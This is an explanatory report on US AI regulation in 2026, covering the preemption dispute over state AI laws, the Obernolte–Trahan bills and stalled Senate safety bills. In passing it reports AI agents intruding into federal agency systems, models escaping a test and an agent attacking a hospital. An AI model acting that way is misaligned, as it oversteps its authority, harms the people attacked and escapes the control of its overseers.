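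The judge would then have to decide what counts as an independent safeguard. An outside audit might be enough, or the court might want its own expert to approve each test. A regulator with technical staff could revise such a standard as models changed, while the parties to a lawsuit would have to go back to court to change it. The order would also bind only OpenAI. If it delayed OpenAI's next model by six months, Google and Anthropic could keep working unless someone sued them too.

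### How much power the government already has

On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he added, as Roll Call reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks have argued more moderately that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

The June action against Anthropic is the best evidence for Trump's claim, since few regulators anywhere could remove a major product from the market in an afternoon. According to WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, officials called the company at 1:15 on a Friday afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Secretary's letter imposing the export controls arrived by 5:21 and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties."

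But that power, though useful for stopping one company, left the others with no rule to follow. Negotiations came next, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* cites a Politico report that Anthropic was drafting a risk framework with the White House. The framework would score how far someone had got past a model's safeguards, which abilities that exposed, and whether the result had any real effect. Trump said on June 21, after meeting Amodei, that he no longer considered him a national security threat, but a company can't plan its testing around the president's opinion of its chief executive.

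Trump has a weaker legal basis for enforcing ordinary safety duties. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt today's cybersecurity and product liability laws would let federal officials hold anyone accountable for harm by AI agents. Courts have few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide the blame between a developer and a customer who gives an agent its instructions. In the hospital case, Larkfield ran the agent itself, so the second question is easy to answer. If a bank had been running it, Larkfield and the bank could have spent years disputing who was to blame.

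Liability also depends on the victim finding out what caused the harm. If Larkfield never told the hospital, the hospital might blame a software fault and never sue. Bessent and Sacks's approach therefore needs a reporting duty to work well. The federal government has powers over broken promises, contractors, attack victims and deliberate hackers, but none of these requires every developer to report incidents.

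The administration had a better legal basis available in Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his own reporting requirement. Section 705 lets the government compel answers even from companies that have made no commitments and do not sell to the government. Officials would have to connect their questions to national defense, which is easier when the incidents involve hacking or government systems. The SI Force called its demand a national security obligation but did not invoke the act.

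## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Most attempts at a comprehensive federal AI law have run into the same dispute over whether it should preempt, or override, the AI laws that states have already passed. Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Opponents don't want to give up the state laws unless Congress replaces them with something at least as strong, because they are the only enforceable US rules written for frontier developers.

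Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution, and Congress can decide how much room to leave the states. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than federal law does, while a floor allows it. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. If that were a ceiling, Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could ignore New York's 72-hour deadline. If it were a floor, Larkfield would still have to meet New York's deadline, and federal law would override only state deadlines longer than 15 days.

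### The case for one national rulebook

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If Illinois requires one kind of safety audit and New York requires another, it has to satisfy both because it can't easily build a separate model for each state. The strictest large state can end up setting the rule for people in other states who never voted for its legislators. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Federal testers can also use classified intelligence, which a state attorney general's office mostly can't.

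Companies also complain about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. The savings would be much smaller if state laws slow adoption much less than CCIA assumes.

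The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* points out that state AI bills range from creating study committees to real regulation, and a study committee places no requirements on Larkfield. California's and New York's frontier laws share their main definitions. Concern about future laws is more reasonable, because each new state could add its own deadline or audit.

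### The case for keeping state laws

Opponents of preemption point out that states have acted and Congress has not. If Congress preempts first and writes standards later, developers could spend years with no enforceable safety rules. States also improve on each other's laws. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, and Illinois added annual independent safety audits for frontier developers, the first such requirement in the country. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Illinois would not have that law if Congress had banned state AI laws in 2025.

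Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, also rejects the claim that state rules will cost the United States its lead over China. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and many of the top AI companies are still in the state. This is weak evidence, since companies don't move in eleven months and the law mostly requires what the big developers already did. It suggests only that a light transparency law does little harm.

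Many of the officials who enforce state law also support a federal one. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The harder disagreement is over whether states may go beyond federal law once Congress has acted, and how strong the federal rules must be to justify stopping them.

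### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending package. The ban came with no federal safety standards in return. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal broadband money, because the fast-track procedure for the package allowed only provisions that affected the budget. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected that states would have to choose between protecting consumers and connecting rural areas to the internet.

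Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz and then abandoned it. She and Cantwell backed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on July 1, 2025. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the ban.

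The margin of the Senate vote overstates the opposition to preemption, because the ban was going to lose once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote showed that senators would not defend a long ban with nothing in its place, but it did not test their support for a shorter ban that came with federal duties.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again less than five months later. Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so lawmakers often attach proposals that might not pass alone. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, news emerged on November 17, 2025, that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the bill, and Trump promoted the idea online the next day. The leaders gave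 up in early December, after members of both parties objected. Attaching preemption to a bill that had to pass would have spared them a separate vote, but it left little time to negotiate the federal standards that might have won over opponents.

### The executive order of December 11, 2025

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of fighting state AI laws in court. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would become ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they had paid for building networks. Cantwell had objected to the same kind of pressure in June, but that version would have gone through Congress.

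The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces EPIC's objections to each later step.

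Butler is right on that point, and the order reflects it by sending government lawyers to ask courts to strike down state laws. Those lawyers must show that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or violates the Constitution. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The lawyers can also argue that a state is interfering with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though almost all the affected farms were in other states. A law that treated out-of-state AI companies worse than local ones would be much easier to challenge.

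### What the order has achieved

The administration has had the most success in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

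The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning the case. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to this outcome, because Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 and Polis, a Democrat, had expressed doubts when he signed it.

On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The theory is that a state may push developers to alter a model's accurate output so that it treats groups more equally. Selling the altered output could then deceive customers, which federal law forbids. But *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) noted that Colorado had repealed its law seven weeks earlier. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the agency interprets federal law, and a judge could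 disagree.

The Justice Department sided with xAI again in August, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views on a case. The ban has little to do with the safety of frontier models.

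MultiState reports that the funding threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its March deadline for naming the onerous state laws. The lack of a list may have strengthened the threat, because legislators who don't know which laws will cost their state money have a reason to avoid passing any AI law. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

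New York and Illinois still completed their frontier laws, and Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him in May to veto. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling. The order had not preempted any state law, though it had discouraged some states from legislating and perhaps helped persuade one to weaken its law.

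### The White House's 2026 proposals

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The law firm Latham & Watkins described the framework as a nonbinding blueprint for a bill that Trump would probably support.

Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law. If a criminal used Larkfield's model to hack a bank, for example, a state could prosecute the criminal but not punish Larkfield for making the model. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They would give up their frontier laws and mostly get in return an assurance that the federal standard would be light. EPIC called the plan "light on protection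 and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

By January, Blackburn had proposed her own bill. Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, describe it as an attempt to put the December order into law and add comprehensive federal rules. It would preempt certain state laws but broadly preserve "generally applicable" ones. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, expected state requirements on bias audits and automated decisions to survive. The bill would have given companies hoping for a single set of rules much less than the White House wanted for them.

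### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Trahan. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that the announcement of Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities motivated her. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, Congress would take over frontier safety from the states for three years. In return, the national duties would be modeled on the state laws, and state attorneys general could help enforce them.

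The draft uses SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large developer. As in California, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, which would cover much the same subjects. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

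The draft's biggest advance over SB 53 is that a licensed private auditor, rather than the company, would judge whether Larkfield's framework was adequate. The auditor would also check whether Larkfield followed it. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards by rule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

However, the draft defines adequate safeguards loosely. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Larkfield could argue that a model likely to speed up cancer research justifies a fairly high chance of disaster, because the definition sets no maximum risk.

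The draft would require companies to report more incidents than state law does. It covers any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, any failure of its safeguards and any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. The $200 million attack on a hospital that falls outside California's and New York's definitions would probably count as a loss of control.

The draft would also establish CAISI by statute within the Commerce Department, so a later president could not simply abolish it. CAISI would evaluate American and foreign systems and analyze the auditors' reports, but its guidelines would remain voluntary. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft included $100 million in funding.

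In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," although Roll Call found that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

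The line between development and deployment would probably have led to a lot of litigation. Suppose a state required any chatbot offered to children to refuse requests for instructions on self-harm. That looks like a rule about deployment, but if Larkfield could comply reliably only by retraining its model, it could argue that the state was regulating development.

### The objections to the draft

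Safety groups liked some of the federal duties but objected to preempting state laws in exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought the protections were too weak to justify stopping the states from regulating. He also said that existing state laws did far more on child safety and consumer protection, but this objection is weaker because the draft would not preempt most of those laws.

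In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" and objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass AI protections. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption.

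I think Carson's point about speed is the strongest. Three years is long enough for several generations of models, and a state that noticed a new danger in the first month would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act. Commerce could update its standards by rule, but an administration that preferred voluntary measures might set very low standards, and the states could do nothing until the three years ran out.

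Supporters answer that a national baseline protects people in states without a frontier law, which is nearly all of them. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the draft largely preserved state authority over deployment and consumer applications. States would also have kept their general consumer laws, which can be powerful. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). But such lawsuits usually come after the harm, and they don't require a company to publish a framework or hire an auditor beforehand.

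### From a ceiling to a floor

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's safety provisions. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how much the provisions changed.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
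| Outside checks | Licensed auditors check compliance and adequacy | Yearly compliance audit; licensed assessors continuously review the very largest developers |
| Official in charge | Secretary of Commerce, with CAISI in support | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
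| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development, for three years | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |

The new bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The government would have to give its reasons, and the developer could get a quick hearing and go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when export controls shut down its models. The new procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of such a risk, though a future administration could try to avoid it by claiming a different reason.

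The preemption clause became narrower but harder to interpret. It stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations," which could leave existing laws in place, but Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group that had criticized the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

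On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into a floor, so that it would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. By December she was also proposing that evaluators work inside the largest labs, that developers report near misses, and that the government be able to order specific fixes.

Under a federal floor, it can be difficult to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required reports within 72 hours of any loss of control, while a state required them within 24 hours but only when someone was injured. The state law would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents. A court could compare the laws provision by provision, which would require Larkfield to follow both, or as a whole, which might leave Larkfield unsure which one applied until a judge ruled.

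### The split in both parties

Republicans disagree about whether states should regulate AI and about what to offer them in exchange for stopping. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said in June that he would look to Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte for a bill. The White House also wanted preemption but was skeptical of the strict requirements on companies that had attracted Trahan. Blackburn helped kill the 2025 moratorium, then wrote her own preemption bill. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill that the administration opposed, later defeated a sitting state senator.

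Democrats mostly agree that frontier developers need binding rules, but they disagree about what to concede in exchange. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California joined Trahan in backing the June draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the same day because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's leaders, agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said that a bill first needed consensus support. Governors were also divided. Polis replaced Colorado's law, while Lamont signed Connecticut's over the industry's objections.

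Trahan's floor makes a deal easier among Democrats because Lieu's allies would no longer have to trade away stronger state laws. It makes a deal with Republicans harder because companies would face a new federal regulator and could still face different, stricter rules in every state. Scalise and the White House would be accepting the strict requirements without the uniformity they wanted in exchange.

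## Why AI safety bills stalled in Congress

The dispute over state law explains only some of the failures in Congress. By September 2026, Congress had been studying AI for three years. That month two senators, one from each party, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill immediately, and each time a single Republican blocked it.

### From the Insight Forums to the Take It Down Act

In September 2023, two months after the first White House commitments, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a series of nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman attended the first one, along with labor and civil rights leaders. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone in the room raised their hands. Four of those five executives signed the Accord three years later.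 Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who later wrote a testing bill, stayed away and complained that the biggest companies were advising senators behind closed doors.

Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums in May 2024. They called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. They were much vaguer on safety, mostly encouraging Senate committees to consider legislation, and they included no bill. The House set up a task force of 24 members from 20 committees. Its leaders, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, later wrote the American Leadership in AI Act. According to the trade news site PYMNTS, the bill's priorities include standards, research, education and the government's own use of AI.

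The best-known AI law of these years, the Take It Down Act, is much narrower. Trump signed it in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The House passed the bill 409–2. Its Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, later held talks on frontier AI, which stalled.

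Other narrow bills have made progress. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill to protect children from AI chatbots. These bills deal with victims who are easy to picture, and Congress can pass the bills without judging how dangerous an unreleased model might be or delaying its release.

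Even a narrow bill can fail. On September 30, 2026, Cruz blocked Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### How one senator can stop a bill

A Senate bill normally starts in a committee, whose members amend the text and vote on it in a meeting called a markup. The majority leader then decides whether the full Senate takes it up. Senators can keep debating a bill indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to stop. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so a bill that every Republican supported would still have needed seven other votes. Ending debate on a contested bill also takes time, because the vote normally comes two days after senators file for it and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow.

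The Senate can skip all of this by unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to pass a bill, and the presiding officer asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bill passes within minutes. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate this way. If one senator objects, the request fails, but the bill can still go through a committee.

A senator who expects an objection may still request unanimous consent to pass a bill, because the request takes little effort and makes an opponent object in public. A blocked request is therefore almost no evidence of how many senators support the bill.

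### Kennedy's button and Warner's board

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their companies' products could threaten humanity's survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several bipartisan efforts that began or revived within a week.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the first attempt to pass a bill on September 16. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company would control. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would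 need a kill switch for a program that analyzes prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused, saying another study could add delay.

Drafters could answer much of Paul's complaint with a threshold like California's 10^26 operations, which would exclude a hospital's own small model. A prescription app that runs on someone else's frontier model would be harder to classify. The bill also has a gap that Paul did not raise, which is that a company will use the switch only if it knows something is wrong. OpenAI, for example, did not notice its agents' intrusions at two federal agencies until outside researchers found them.

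Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to advance an AI safety bill on September 29, the day of the White House lunch. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.

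If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, wanted to release a model on October 1, the board would need access by August 17. Under Trump's June order, Larkfield could decline to take part.

Warner's bill would also require developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat to national security. The 30-day deadline is twice as long as California's 15 days and ten times as long as New York's 72 hours, though the bill may cover incidents that the state laws leave out.

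Warner told the Senate that the request was "as pared down as possible," but in some ways it went further than the Secure A.I. Development Act, which he had introduced in July. That bill would have required companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and technical details 21 days before release, and fined those that failed to comply at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Incident reporting would have been voluntary under the bill, as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) noted.

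Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, arguing that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also described AI development as a race with China and said Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner."

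His complaint about haste had some merit, because the bill was so new that it had no number, and the Senate would have created a regulator for some of the country's most valuable companies without a committee vote. But Cruz was negotiating his own AI bill in private, and nobody had published its text.

Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, responded to the case for self-regulation by asking whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate the same week.

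### The other proposals

The talks that Cruz preferred also included Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the draft. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

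This proposal was far stronger than the Accord, and the Republican who controls the Senate's schedule was helping to write it. A power to block releases would go further than the duties Roll Call describes in Warner's bill. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

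The talks had stopped by September 29, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said the two sides had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, already a year old, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. In mid-September they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." On the day of the lunch, Hawley also called for mandatory testing in a Washington Post op-ed.

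In the House, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Unlike Kennedy's bill, this one would work even if the company did not want to stop. It would also give the government explicit power to do what it did to Anthropic in June with export controls.

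Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed the most drastic bill. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

| Proposal | Main duty | Who is in charge | Fate before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Advanced AI goes through a federal testing program | Energy Department | Sponsors asked for a vote; none took place |
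| Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut models down; obey emergency orders | Homeland Security | House left without acting |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Build a kill switch into advanced models | Companies control the switch | Paul objected on September 16 |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Give access 45 days before release; adopt safety plans; report incidents | New board in the Commerce Department | Cruz objected on September 29 |
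| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Still in dispute | Talks stalled with no public text |
| Sanders's bill | Do not build superintelligence | New Cabinet department | Sponsors unveiled it a week before the Senate left |

Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. A House Republican introduced one in June that would make developers report serious safety failures, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Including the Obernolte–Trahan bill, Congress had at least five bipartisan or Republican proposals for binding duties on AI developers, but no proposal had enough support to pass.

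### The president and the Speaker

Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" in mid-September. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." He seems to have meant that such requests could not be sincere or sensible. But a company may reasonably want a rule that also binds its competitors, especially if it thinks it would fall behind if it were careful alone.

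Republican Senators Kennedy, Hawley and Moran sponsored bills despite Trump's opposition, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina openly rejected the word "hoax." Trump's opposition probably mattered more to the party's leaders. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch the day after his post.

In March 2026, the Trump White House asked for a federal AI law, provided that it regulated lightly and overrode state rules. Senator Mark Warner replied that the proposal takes "some steps in the right direction but lacks significant substance" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, 2026).

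In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson was a more direct obstacle, because the Speaker largely decides which bills reach the floor. On September 15 he said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and argued that they could slow down without the government if they wanted to. That argument overlooks the competition that discourages any developer from slowing down alone. Two weeks later, outside the White House, he promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation.

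House members can force a vote without the Speaker's consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. In September 2026, that would have required every Democrat and a few Republicans, but the Democrats did not agree on a bill.

### The fear of losing to China

Johnson also warned that the United States could not have "a moratorium on the development of AI" because it would lose its edge to China. In the same post as his "hoax" remark, Trump claimed that China's president had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

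The argument is strong against Sanders's ban, which would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. It is much weaker against the other bills, because none of them is a moratorium. Larkfield could keep training its next model while Warner's board examined the current one. It might also finish its own safety tests during the board's 45-day review, so the bill would delay the release by less than 45 days. Kennedy's bill would add engineering work but no waiting period.

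A power to block releases is harder to defend on this ground, since officials might hold back a model for months. Yet Cruz, who cited the race with China when objecting to Warner, was helping to draft a bill with that power. His fear of China therefore does not seem to make him reject strict rules, though it gives him a reason to demand uniform ones in return.

### Which agency should do it

The bills in the table would variously assign responsibility to the Energy Department, Homeland Security, a new board in Commerce or a new department. Warner himself switched from proposing the NSA in July to proposing his board in September.

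Each department has something in its favor. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have classified computers and staff who know how to keep dangerous knowledge secret. Homeland Security has the cybersecurity agency CISA, and Commerce has CAISI's experience testing models. Lori Trahan prefers Commerce because, according to Roll Call, she wants AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" and not inside the security agencies. Commerce, however, kept its June order against Anthropic secret.

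The choice of department also shifts power inside Congress, because different committees oversee different departments. But rivalry between committees can't be the whole explanation, because Cruz objected to giving Commerce so much power even though his own committee oversees it. His demand for independent judges suggests he was more worried about officials acting without a check. Negotiators could meet that objection by allowing a quick appeal to a court, as the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft and the FRONTIER Act both do.

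This obstacle looks easier to overcome than the others. Senators who agree that Larkfield must submit its model for testing can usually bargain over which body should receive it. The disagreement is harder to resolve when it hides a more basic one about whether the tester should be a government official, a private auditor or the company itself.

### The election calendar

The House planned to leave the week of September 14 and return after the November 3 election. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but he did not. The Senate stayed until the end of the month, but John Barrasso, its second-ranking Republican, pointed to the short time left and other priorities. By September 28, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was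 a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The alarm of early September produced no law that month because a bill that needs 60 votes can hardly get through two chambers in three weeks, even when people agree on it. Before he tried to pass an AI bill, Kennedy told reporters that doing so would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably during the lame duck as well (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

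The congressional calendar does little to explain why the bills stalled during the rest of the year. Congress was in session when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025 and when CAISI's testers were examining Claude Mythos Preview's successors in June 2026. Cruz scheduled a markup before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

### Lobbying and election money

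AI developers have spent more on lobbying as Congress has given them more attention. According to their disclosure reports, OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though much of that was unrelated to AI. These totals predate nearly all the bills in the table. The reports also don't list how much a company spent on each bill or whether it supported or opposed it.

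Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Members of Congress would have noticed that sponsoring a safety bill could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

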